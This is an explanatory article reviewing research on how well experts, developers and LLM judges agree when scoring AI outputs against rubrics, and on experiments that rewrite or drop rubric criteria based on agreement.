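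The original HealthBench paper (Arora et al., 2025) reports lower agreement between physicians, at 55 to 75 percent, and the same range for agreement between the LLM judge and physicians. The figures are probably lower because HealthBench uses macro-F1, which for two raters is the average of their agreement on passes and their agreement on fails. In the 100-output example these were 0.88 and 0.50, so macro-F1 is 0.69. Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro-F1 between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme, which is close to the original paper's range. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building clinical language models, recalculated the overall figure from the same verdicts and reports 0.672 for physicians and 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B.

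### What the choice of criterion explains

Borgohain and Mariathas next estimated how much of the variation in the verdicts goes with the criterion and how much with the physician:

| Source of variation | Share of variance in verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| Which criterion | 15.8% |
| Which physician | 2.4% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The criterion's share reflects differences in how hard the criteria are to meet. It does not measure disagreement, because two physicians can agree perfectly that most answers fail a hard criterion.

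The physician's share reflects differences in leniency. Although small, it corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points in the pass rate, so two physicians picked at random would differ by about 7 points on average. This gives a rough benchmark for developers. The invented engineer's pass rate was 16 points higher than the physician's, a gap that would be unusual between two physicians, although the kappa would not be. Excluding the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual scoring patterns lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 points.

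Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent of the variance to disagreement specific to each case and to physicians' own inconsistency. That seems too strong, because their model has no separate term for the answer, so the remainder also includes differences in quality that both physicians noticed. Their figures allow a rough estimate of each part. With yes/no verdicts, the variance between physicians on the same case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60 percent of the total, and roughly 23 of the 81.8 points are differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

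A second analysis avoids this problem by testing what predicts disagreement. The criterion explains 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. So knowing which criterion a physician is applying helps little in predicting whether a colleague will disagree about a particular answer.

Some criteria are more contentious than others, even though the choice of criterion explains little of the variance in whether physicians disagree. One estimate of that share, 3.9 percent, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the dispute rate. Physicians would split on roughly 14 percent of cases under a criterion one standard deviation below the average and 31 percent under a criterion one standard deviation above it. The share of variance is small because even a 31 percent rate leaves a lot of doubt about whether physicians will split on any single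 case. Grouped by subject, the rates run from 19.2 percent for criteria on hedging to 30.0 percent for criteria on seeking context. A team could reduce its disputes noticeably by improving its worst criteria, but even the better ones would leave about one case in seven in dispute.

The analysis also compares existing criteria with one another, so it can't detect the effect of any vagueness that all 34 share. In the closest thing to a test of wording, three LLMs sorted the parts of each criterion into factual, procedural and normative ones, though they agreed only moderately. Criteria with more normative parts, which call for a judgment of what is good or appropriate, drew slightly more disputes. A statistical model using this measure and two measures of length explained 1.2 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed on a case.

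Smaller studies show larger gaps between criteria. Chi and colleagues' two trained raters agreed far more closely on soothing than on endorsing. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports median agreement among three experts of 0.53 on empathy and 0.28 on fluency. The experts agreed least on fluency, which is odd because judging it needs no expertise. One possible reason is the prevalence effect, since nearly all the texts may have been fluent.

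### Borderline answers and missing context

Physicians rarely disagreed about answers that were clearly good. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that passed it. Physicians split on 1.9 percent of cases where that share was above 94 percent, and on 38.5 percent where it was below half. The fitted curve shows disagreement falling again for answers that almost everyone failed.

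Part of this pattern arises because quality and disagreement are calculated from the same verdicts. An answer that received only passes, for example, cannot have any disputes. When the researchers left the case being examined out of the quality measure, the share of disagreement that quality explained fell from 8.3 to 3.0 percent, so a modest effect remains. Pathology has a similar pattern. In a breast biopsy study they cite, pathologists' readings were concordant 75.3 percent of the time overall but only 48 percent for atypia, a borderline diagnosis.

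In a separate consensus process, physicians labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Uncertainty is reducible if a follow-up question would remove it, as when a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. It is irreducible if, for example, the parent gives every relevant detail but trials of the medicine conflict.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
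| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 with reducible uncertainty (missing or ambiguous information) and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 with none, so reducible uncertainty multiplies the odds by about 2.55. Real medical uncertainty makes no detectable difference, although the confidence interval allows for odds up to a quarter higher. This is perhaps because physicians who know that the evidence is mixed can agree that a good answer should say so. But if a child's weight is missing, one physician may assume a typical weight and pass the answer, while another fails it for not asking.

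Borgohain and Mariathas point out that the labels explain only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that most of the disagreement is structural. The practical effect could still be substantial, because about 31 percent of disputes in this sample would disappear if the conversations with reducible uncertainty had the same dispute rate as those with none.

That is a best case, since nobody added the missing information and had physicians score again. The published comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for the criterion. The three groups together have a dispute rate of 19.2 percent, the same as the criteria on hedging, so the finding may come from that subject alone. In a separate set of labels covering 3,230 cases, physicians also disagreed more when context was missing. They split on 35.3 percent of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and 25.8 percent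 where it had enough.

The main limit of the analysis is that only two physicians scored most cases. When they disagree, there is no way to tell whether the cause is a careless slip, a minority view or an even division of medical opinion. No physician scored the same case twice, so some disagreements may involve physicians who would have scored the case differently a second time. In another pathology study that the researchers cite, pathologists who re-read cases of atypia matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

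The text gives little help to teams that want to predict which outputs experts will disagree about and send only those to a second expert. A model using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models that used numerical representations of the full text's meaning did no better than guessing.

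### The same criteria with different outputs

If disagreement depends partly on the case being scored, agreement should change when the outputs change, even if the criteria stay the same. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example, although the study had a different aim. It tested a Canvas Medical system that listens to a medical appointment and updates the patient's record. Canvas Medical paid for the work and employs several of the researchers.

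For each of 823 cases, two clinicians separately wrote a rubric for the note the system should produce. Each also chose the best and worst of several notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if an LLM using it scored the clinician's best note above the worst one in every run. They then had seven versions of the system produce ten notes per case, and the LLM scored each note with both clinicians' rubrics.

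They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Ten notes form 45 pairs, and tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of the pairs.

Median agreement (tau) was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of the system and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. The clinicians' rubrics stayed the same, but the notes' median score rose from about 84 to 95 percent when the system moved to newer language models. When most notes are good, their ranking depends on small differences, and clinicians disagree about which of these matter. A team may therefore find lower agreement after improving its system and blame the criteria, even though they are no worse than before.

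The tau values reflect how far two experts ask for the same things. They don't show how often two clinicians would give the same verdict, because an LLM did all the scoring. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators also wrote their own rubrics for questions about business cases, but they scored the answers themselves. Only 46.7 percent of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one case the scores ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

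Agreement between experts who use the same rubric also varies with the model whose outputs they score. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts from a group of 90 physicians in China, mostly residents, with those from a group of 45, mostly more senior attending physicians. Both groups scored answers from 11 models to the same 250 cases on 30 yes/no criteria per case, which gives 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's.

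Agreement was often poor on answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to an emergency department. The criteria were the same for every model, so they can't explain the difference between models. The raters might explain some of it, since the same physicians didn't always score every model's answers. One group marked 51.0 percent of criteria as met and the other 54.3 percent, so residents and attending physicians were about equally lenient. Residents are much closer to attending physicians than developers are.

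Sometimes the outputs contain little that a criterion can be applied to. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), counselling experts rated conversations between an AI counsellor and an AI client. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.20 to 0.26 on four criteria and 0.03 on a fifth, how the counsellor responds to a client's reluctance to change. The experts noted that the simulated clients showed little resistance or ambivalence. Rewording the criterion would hardly help raters agree when the counsellor had so little reluctance to respond to.

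### Approving a criterion and applying it

Having experts approve the wording of criteria first doesn't ensure that they will agree on whether an answer meets them. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria for Japan. Two physicians who hadn't worked on a case then reviewed its criteria and, in the same session, scored a model's answer against them. Both physicians approved 93.6 percent of the criteria without change, but they gave the same verdict only 75.6 percent of the time.

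More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. In one example, one criterion awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication, and another deducted 10 for the same advice. They attribute the conflict to several physicians writing criteria without reconciling them. Experts who apply such a rubric may agree on every verdict and still get a score that makes no sense.

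Expert agreement was higher in a German study with a simpler task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to each of 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. The physicians had no joint training but could see a reference answer. In finance, *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports three experts' scores on 460 items from financial models that AI agents built.

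Three biomedical experts with PhDs agreed only moderately, even though the criteria were narrow, in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, in which Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested their own company's search tool for scientific papers. Each question came with a list of two to four claims that a good answer should make. The experts only had to decide whether an answer stated each claim, contradicted it or didn't address it.

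| Study | What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer met a general medical criterion | about 78% | kappa just under 0.4 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Whether an answer met a criterion written for the case | 75.6% | kappa 0.51 |
| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Whether an answer stated a given claim | not reported | alpha 0.53 |
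| Philipp and colleagues | Whether an exam answer was correct | 84.1% | kappa 0.61 |
| *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* | Items in a financial model | 89.4% | kappa 0.85 |

The first kappa is calculated here from the published rates. The physicians in Japan agreed slightly less often than those in HealthBench, but their kappa is clearly higher, probably because passes made up a smaller majority of their verdicts. Ranking these projects by either column would be a mistake.

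The German kappa of 0.61 also excludes answers that either physician declined to judge. The median physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. The same ten physicians had an alpha of only 0.21 when rating how difficult the questions were. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61, but a single physician compared with the majority of the other nine reached 0.71. A developer with a kappa of 0.65 against the panel's majority would therefore agree with it less than a typical physician does, despite exceeding 0.61.

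Before the experts began, Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum alphas of 0.80 for whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 for the three-way choice. The experts reached 0.53 and 0.49. The company's LLM judge matched the experts' majority on 90 percent of claims, but Dorm and Vesterbacka rightly didn't call it adequate, because the experts had missed the minimums.

Alpha ranged from 0.75 for questions on sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims. All three experts labelled every question in the shared sample, presumably including some outside their own fields. If so, "expert" was too broad a category, and a cardiologist may have scored an immunology answer more like a well-read developer than like an immunologist.

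### Experts with different standards

In HealthBench, differences in leniency between physicians explained little of the variation. One person's standard can matter far more when there are only three or four experts, as on most teams. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, using a 1-to-5 scale with each level described. They had a 90-minute session beforehand to practise and discuss their differences, but the intraclass correlation for a single rater was still only between 0.09 and 0.30 on every quality.

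Agreement was worst on whether a response made the limits of an AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of responses a 2, while another used 3, 4 and 5. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases. In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

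Rewording the criterion could easily make these scores agree, since nearly anyone can tell whether a response "tells the user that it is an AI". But the psychiatrists would still disagree about whether a good response has to do so, and the new criterion would reflect only one psychiatrist's view. Averaging their scores is no better because, as Jafari and colleagues argue, an average of 2 and 4 represents a standard that neither expert holds.

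*VERA-MH* (2026) reports higher agreement in mental health. Practising clinicians who had calibrated their scoring reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 when they rated simulated conversations for safety. The rubric's developers had narrowed its questions and arranged them so that one answer leads to the next. The two projects used different conversations and raters, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in agreement came from the questions.

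Researchers have studied disagreement among lawyers for longer, mostly in how they grade students' written answers. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade such answers, Nagl (2026) describes 15 German exam scripts, each marked by 15 or 16 people who had a sample solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. In 1968, 17 American law professors graded one set of essays. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, while that of their average grade was 0.96. Nagl concludes that rubrics reduce such differences but don't eliminate them.

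German examination law accepts some disagreement between examiners. Examiners may set their own standards for a task if they apply them equally to every script, but they may not mark a defensible solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer. Similarly, when a team relies on one expert, a developer's scores may differ from the expert's only because of that expert's preferences.

Experts may also share a sense of quality that the rubric misses. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys judged legal work that an LLM had written at three intended levels of quality. When they chose the better of two documents, the results matched the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 when they scored documents against expert-written rubrics. The gap was much smaller for individual judgments, where the intended winner came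 out ahead 67 percent of the time in direct comparisons and 54 percent with rubrics. The intended order is an imperfect standard because it came from the instructions given to the LLM. Still, if attorneys can see a difference that their scores don't reflect, wording the existing criteria more clearly won't necessarily capture it.

### How far rewording can reach

Low agreement between experts on a criterion is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the criterion is badly worded. In the invented example, two physicians scored 100 outputs for safe dosing advice and disagreed on 26, with a kappa of 0.36. Suppose the team reads those 26 and asks both physicians for their reasons. In 14, the user left out something important, such as a child's weight, and the physicians made different assumptions about it. In 6, they interpreted "safe" differently. The other 6 are close calls that either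 physician might score differently a week later.

A perfect rewording of "safe" would settle 6 disputes and raise kappa to about 0.50, assuming the pass rates stay the same. Filling in the missing facts would settle 14 and raise it to about 0.70. The team could learn this only by reading the disputes, because the original kappa doesn't depend on what caused them.

Adding facts makes the questions less realistic, though, because real users leave things out, and a system that does well only on complete questions may be unsafe in practice. The team could instead keep the incomplete questions and add a criterion such as "asks for the child's weight before giving a dose". This settles what the system should do when information is missing, and a developer can check it as easily as a physician can. But the physicians first have to agree that asking is the right response, and some may prefer an answer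 that gives doses for a range of weights.

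## Experiments that rewrite or remove criteria

Reading disputed outputs one by one takes experts' time, so several research groups have tried to improve rubrics using agreement figures alone. They find the criteria on which raters disagree most, then rewrite or remove them. The raters in these experiments are mostly LLM judges, and none of the experiments compares developers with domain experts.

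The logic also applies to people, because engineers who share a blind spot agree just as models do. The effect sizes probably differ, though. A developer and a physician often disagree because only one of them has treated patients, while two model judges trained on much the same text have less reason to differ in that way. A rewrite that increases agreement between model judges may therefore do little to increase it between a developer and a physician.

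### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether rewriting the most contested parts of a rubric makes model judges agree more with each other, and whether it also makes them agree more with people. Their rewriting procedure uses no human scores. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first splits the rubric into separate clauses. Five judges from three companies then give a verdict on each clause for a sample of outputs. Han and Kim measure how contested a clause is by the share of the ten pairs of judges whose verdicts differ. In each part of the rubric, the editor rewrites the most contested clauses, up to half of them and at most five, using the outputs that split the judges and the judges' written reasons. Where possible, the new clause comes with examples of outputs that all five judges passed and outputs that all five failed.

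Other edits to a rubric might help just as much as rewriting its contested clauses. Huynh, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that adding examples and context significantly improved judges' agreement with people, depending on the domain and the judge. To test whether choosing contested clauses matters, Han and Kim therefore added a control in which the same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses that the procedure had not selected, 23 in each version. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, and decided that a change in alpha would count as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero.

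The judges scored news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat replies (USR Topical-Chat), all of which already had human scores:

| Dataset | Change in alpha between judges | Change in alpha compared with editing other clauses | Change in agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
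| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows aren't comparable.

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and editing other clauses produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' agreement with the experts who had scored the summaries did not detectably change, with an interval for the change in Kendall's tau of −0.037 to 0.021. Han and Kim didn't test for equivalence, so a small effect is possible, but even a gain of 0.021 would mean that judges and experts ranked only about one more pair of summaries in a hundred the same way.

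This is probably because an editor who rewrites an unclear clause has to choose one reading of it, and the judges' verdicts don't show which reading the experts had in mind. The two designers who disagreed about "playful" are an example. If the editor decides it means creative language but the expert meant bright colours, all five judges will look for creative language, and they will agree with each other but not with the expert.

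On all three datasets, the judges matched people slightly better after the editor rewrote the uncontested clauses than after it rewrote the contested ones. The interval for each difference includes zero, though only just on SummEval, so this may be chance.

The other two datasets showed no effect that met the standards set in advance. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those five covered 15 percent of the cases. Disagreement on them would have had to fall by about half for alpha over all the cases to rise by 0.05. None of the five came with examples, so only their wording changed. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which is not significant after correcting for the nine comparisons in the study. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities, which left less room for improvement.

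Three of the five judges are Claude models and so is the editor, so the rewritten clauses may suit those judges in particular.

The researchers also found an error that this procedure could easily miss. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response should fail if it asks the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges passed a response that consisted only of questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response should fail, then returned "true" for "criteria met". Rewording the criterion without the double negative could fix this. But if all five judges had made the same mistake, the measured disagreement would have been zero and the procedure would have left the criterion unchanged.

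### Keeping only the criteria that judges agree on

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same kind of disagreement to remove criteria. They give each criterion a measurability score, which estimates how often all the judges will reach the same verdict:

score = (1 + responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + responses scored)

The added 1 and 2 come from the prior, which treats every rate of agreement as equally likely before anyone has scored anything. With no data, the score is one half. At the strictest setting that Chen and colleagues tested, the filter keeps a criterion only if it scores at least 0.80. In an invented example, three judges score 15 responses from a health assistant:

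| Criterion | Responses with a unanimous verdict | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names a medicine | 15 | 16 / 17 = 0.94 | Kept |
| Keeps a supportive tone | 13 | 14 / 17 = 0.82 | Kept |
| Gives a dose that is safe with the user's other medicines | 12 | 13 / 17 = 0.76 | Dropped |

The prior affects the score most when there are few responses. If the judges agree on both of two responses, the score is 3/4 and the filter still drops the criterion. The filter is therefore more likely to drop criteria written for a single query, because there may be only a few responses to apply them to.

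Still, the filter is less strict than the method it replaces, which kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every response. If each of three judges independently makes errors 4.5 percent of the time, all three agree on about 87 percent of responses. Only about a quarter of criteria would then be kept with 10 responses, and about 6 percent with 20. Requiring perfect agreement therefore removes more criteria as the number of responses grows, even if the criteria are well worded.

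On JudgmentBench, the legal benchmark, the filter raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The second figure is for a shorter rubric whose remaining criteria were no better than before. Chen and colleagues don't report how many JudgmentBench criteria the filter kept, so it isn't clear how much coverage was lost. On financial reports, the filter kept 286 of 624 criteria for one kind of task and 81 of 195 for another, less than half of each. Kappa there reached 0.97, but the reference labels also came from an LLM, so choosing criteria on which LLMs agree would probably raise kappa whether or not the criteria were good.

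The measurability score also poorly predicted which legal criteria would match the human labels. Its correlation with agreement was 0.59 and 0.56 on the two kinds of financial task but only 0.13 on JudgmentBench, where it accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in agreement.

The large rise in kappa is a little puzzling, because the score predicted so little. Pooling may be part of the reason. Judges are most often unanimous on criteria that nearly every response passes or nearly every response fails, and mixing the two kinds inflates a pooled kappa. Human verdicts may also have helped to choose the criteria. Chen and colleagues say the filter needs no human labels, but for a later experiment they describe the JudgmentBench panel as five raters, including both humans and LLMs. If the filter used that panel's agreement, human verdicts helped to select the criteria and were then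 used to measure agreement on them.

The score does not correct for chance agreement, so it favors criteria with very high or very low pass rates. Three judges who each pass a random 95 percent of responses will be unanimous on about 86 out of 100, for a score of 87 / 102 = 0.85. If half the responses meet a criterion and each judge is right 92 percent of the time, the three will be unanimous on about 78, for a score of 0.77. The filter keeps the first criterion and drops the second. A later step in CalibratedRubric favors criteria that separate good systems from bad ones. This step may remove some criteria that passed the filter through chance agreement, but it cannot restore useful ones that the filter dropped.

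The filter also does not correct for leniency that the judges share. On JudgmentBench, the LLM judges gave a positive verdict 55.6 to 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent in the human labels. When all the judges pass something that a lawyer would fail, their agreement raises the criterion's score.

### Why two raters are too few

Chen and colleagues require at least three judges for the filter. When three judges split two to one, there is still a majority verdict, and the filter can keep a criterion that has a few such splits. With two judges, every disagreement is a tie, so the score only measures how often they agreed, and there is no third verdict to suggest which judge was the outlier. Chen and colleagues found no additional gain on the two benchmarks where they had only two judges.

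A team with one developer and one expert is in the same position. In the earlier 100-output example, the engineer and the physician agreed on whether "the dosing advice is safe" for 80 outputs. The score is 81 / 102 = 0.79, so the filter would drop the criterion and the team would lose its check on dosing. Yet in 18 of the 20 disagreements, the engineer passed the output and the physician failed it, quite possibly because the physician had noticed a danger.

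A second physician would be much more useful than a second engineer, because the team could then compare the engineer with an expert baseline. Adding a second engineer wouldn't help. If the two engineers gave identical verdicts, the score would stay at 0.79 and the majority vote would still pass 88 percent of outputs.

An agreement threshold of 0.80 is demanding even when only experts score the outputs. Physicians agreed on about 78 percent of HealthBench cases, so a filter that applied this threshold to their agreement would drop a typical HealthBench criterion.

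### A rubric that raised agreement and changed the grades

Rewriting can also change the standard that raters apply. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from clinical notes to test whether LLM judges would notice. To do this, they needed to grade each error in a note as critical, supporting or peripheral, based on how much it would matter.

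Two models that graded the same 171 possible errors without a written rubric agreed 66 percent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.177. The disagreement mostly went in one direction. Of the 52 errors that one model labeled supporting, the other labeled 37 critical.

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric that replaces the general question of how important an error is with a fixed series of narrower questions. An error is critical if it could plausibly lead the next clinician to do something different, or if it removes a safeguard, such as a recorded allergy. It is supporting if it only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is undecided between two grades chooses the lower one.

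With this rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.662, up from 0.177 in the first test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different pairs of graders. The first pair were successive generations of one model family, and the second came from different families and graded a larger set of 683 possible errors. When the researchers used the harder design of the first test again, this time with the rubric, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56. The rubric probably raised agreement, but by less than the full difference between 0.177 and 0.662.

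The rubric also made the grades more severe. Among 472 errors that one model family graded both ways, the share rated critical rose from 51 percent without the rubric to 64 percent with it. The rubric's first question may explain this, since it is easy to imagine some clinician acting differently over almost any detail.

It's hard to say whether the new grades are too severe. One of the researchers, a physician, graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades and rated only 3 of the models' 7 critical facts as critical. In a second blind sample, weighted towards critical grades, the physician agreed on 3 of 15. After reading the model's reasons, the physician changed five more to critical. One was a cough that seemed minor until the physician considered it alongside calf findings that suggested a clot in the lung. The physician may have graded too quickly the first time, or may have found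 the model persuasive.

In a companion project, a clinician who had no part in the study gave the same grade as the rubric on 9 of 12 findings and a lower grade on the other 3. The physician author, however, gave a higher grade than the rubric on 4 of 20 findings. These samples are too small to show whether clinicians tend to grade higher or lower than the rubric.

A team that rewrites a severity criterion should compare the grades before and after the change, as well as the agreement. For example, if the team won't launch a system with more than ten critical faults in a test, a rewrite that causes another 13 percent of faults to be graded critical makes the launch rule stricter, even though nobody decided to change it.

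In the same study, judges that looked for missing information in a whole note did little better than chance, and neither rewording nor taking votes among repeated judgments made them useful. Having a model list the facts in the consultation and check the note for each one helped, but the two versions of this approach caught only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with missing facts, with false alarms on about 3 and 6 percent of intact notes.

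### Dropping a criterion for one response

Sometimes a sound criterion doesn't apply to the response being scored. Suppose the criterion is "asks for the child's weight before giving a dose" and the response recommends no medicine. One rater may pass the response because nothing went wrong, while another may fail it because it never asks for the weight. This disagreement doesn't justify removing the criterion from the rubric.

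*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training models on rubric scores. A judge scores each response five times on each criterion, and the method automatically ignores a criterion for all responses to a prompt if the judge's inconsistency appears to outweigh the real differences between responses. Two human experts checked the method by marking each response on each criterion as Pass, Fail or Drop, where Drop meant that the criterion shouldn't count for that particular response. A third expert settled their disagreements.

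On a set of finance and law tasks, the experts' final label was Drop for 12.6 to 14.6 percent of cases. If raters on similar tasks can only pass or fail a response, roughly one in seven of their verdicts may concern a criterion that doesn't apply.

Yin and colleagues also report that one judge's agreement with the experts rose from 72 to 96 percent once the method and the experts could both drop cases. Dropping can't explain the whole rise, because the method, the experts or both dropped only about 16 percent of the cases. Even if all of those had been disagreements, about 12 of the original 28 percentage points of disagreement should have remained, but fewer than 2 did. The experts' share of Drops also differs between judges, although the cases were the same. Something else must have changed, such as the experts' labels, so the 96 percent is weak evidence for the filter.

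A Drop option is still useful for a developer and an expert, but the team should follow Yin and colleagues and count a dropped case as agreement only when both raters drop it. Otherwise, a rater could raise agreement by dropping the hard cases. Deciding whether a criterion applies can also take expertise. A developer who doesn't know that a cold remedy contains acetaminophen may drop "warns about a double dose" when scoring a response that needs that warning.

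### Whether to filter by agreement

The case for filtering is that noisy criteria can mislead developers. If a score depends on who applied the criterion or when, a team may change its system in response to noise. The training results in RAR² are the best evidence for filtering. A small model trained with the filter scored 49.7 percent on HealthBench, compared with 46.2 percent without it. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, experts preferred the filtered model's answer 72 times and the other model's 9 times. Removing the same proportion of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1 percent, so the benefit depended on which criteria were removed.

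However, RAR² measures whether one judge gives the same scores again, not whether two raters agree. A developer and a physician could each be consistent and still disagree on half the outputs. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Yin and colleagues made the judge more consistent by having it always choose the likeliest next word, its agreement with experts fell by more than 15 percent. With a stricter filter that removed about a quarter of the HealthBench criteria, the score was 44.6 percent, lower than with no filter.

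The main objection is that the dropped criteria may be the ones that need expertise. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), two LLM judges gave 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10 to a pitch for a tutoring company in China, although China had banned for-profit school tutoring in 2021. When judges had to recall relevant knowledge and write their own criteria before scoring, the judge that had given 9.3 lowered its score to 6.5, the other stayed at 9.9, and a third gave 3.7. An agreement filter would have favored the first set of scores, even though they didn't reflect the ban.

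This procedure lowered judges' agreement across two models' writing, but part of the drop probably came from each judge using different criteria. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so they can't show that the later verdicts were more accurate overall. Agreement rose, however, for education and academic writing. Knowledge can therefore increase agreement between raters where a field has settled standards, and a filter wouldn't necessarily remove every expert criterion.

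A bad criterion can also escape removal because repeated verdicts on it agree. In the clinical-notes study, the physician reviewed six notes that the strongest whole-note judge had passed in all three of its runs, and confirmed that each was missing a fact. One of the missing facts was a drug allergy. A filter based on repeated verdicts would not have flagged that judge's criterion.

None of these experiments sorts the dropped criteria by whether they need expertise, so the objection remains plausible but untested. The weak correlation on JudgmentBench is consistent with it, but physicians disagreed only slightly more often on HealthBench criteria that called for judging what is appropriate than on other criteria. Yin and colleagues limit the risk by never removing criteria with a large weight, which is sensible if an expert set the weights.

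Some filters don't use disagreement between raters. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese conversations, removes criteria that every system passes or every system fails, and criteria whose verdict changes when the same judge scores again. It also removes a criterion if the two best systems fail it and the worst passes. That last rule assumes the overall ranking is right. If the two highest-ranked health assistants never ask about other medicines and the lowest-ranked one does, the rule would remove a criterion that a pharmacist would especially want to keep.

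These results support removing a few criteria that a judge can't apply consistently, but not deleting a criterion because a developer and an expert disagree on it. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The same approach would work for a filter that drops criteria. CalibratedRubric dropped 338 criteria from the larger set of financial tasks, and an expert who spent half a minute on each could read them all in under three hours and mark the ones worth rewriting.

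## How teams report settling disagreements and retiring criteria

Teams can use agreement figures to find the criteria scorers disagree on, but people still have to settle the disputed scores and decide what to do about each criterion. Several teams have described how they do this. Most of them sell evaluation tools, training or advice, and they generally don't compare their procedure with an alternative. Their agreement figures are for pairs of experts, or for an expert and an LLM judge, so they are better evidence of how a procedure works than of how a developer would score.

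### Scoring separately before talking

Databricks, a data company that sells tools for building LLM judges, has experts score a small batch of outputs separately and checks their agreement before they score more. In one case it describes, three experts gave the same output a 1, a 5 and a neutral score. A team that finds this in the first batch can settle what the criterion means before the experts spend days applying it differently.

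Databricks reports a reliability of 0.6 with this approach, against a typical 0.3, but doesn't name the coefficient, so the gain is hard to assess. In the 100-output example, the same verdicts from the engineer and the physician gave values from 0.38 to 0.71, depending on the coefficient.

Measuring agreement only after a discussion can make a criterion look much better than it is. Suppose the engineer and the physician discuss their 20 disputes, and the engineer changes 15 passes to fails. Kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.87, but the criterion's wording hasn't changed, and the engineer may be no better at scoring the next output.

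An expert who sees an LLM judge's verdict before scoring is also less independent. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes a judge that Husain built for Honeycomb to evaluate a feature that turns plain-language questions into database queries. Husain sent the company's expert, Phillip Carter, a spreadsheet with each question, the query, and the judge's critique and verdict. Carter filled in another version of the spreadsheet, which Husain used to improve the judge's prompt. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90 percent of the time.

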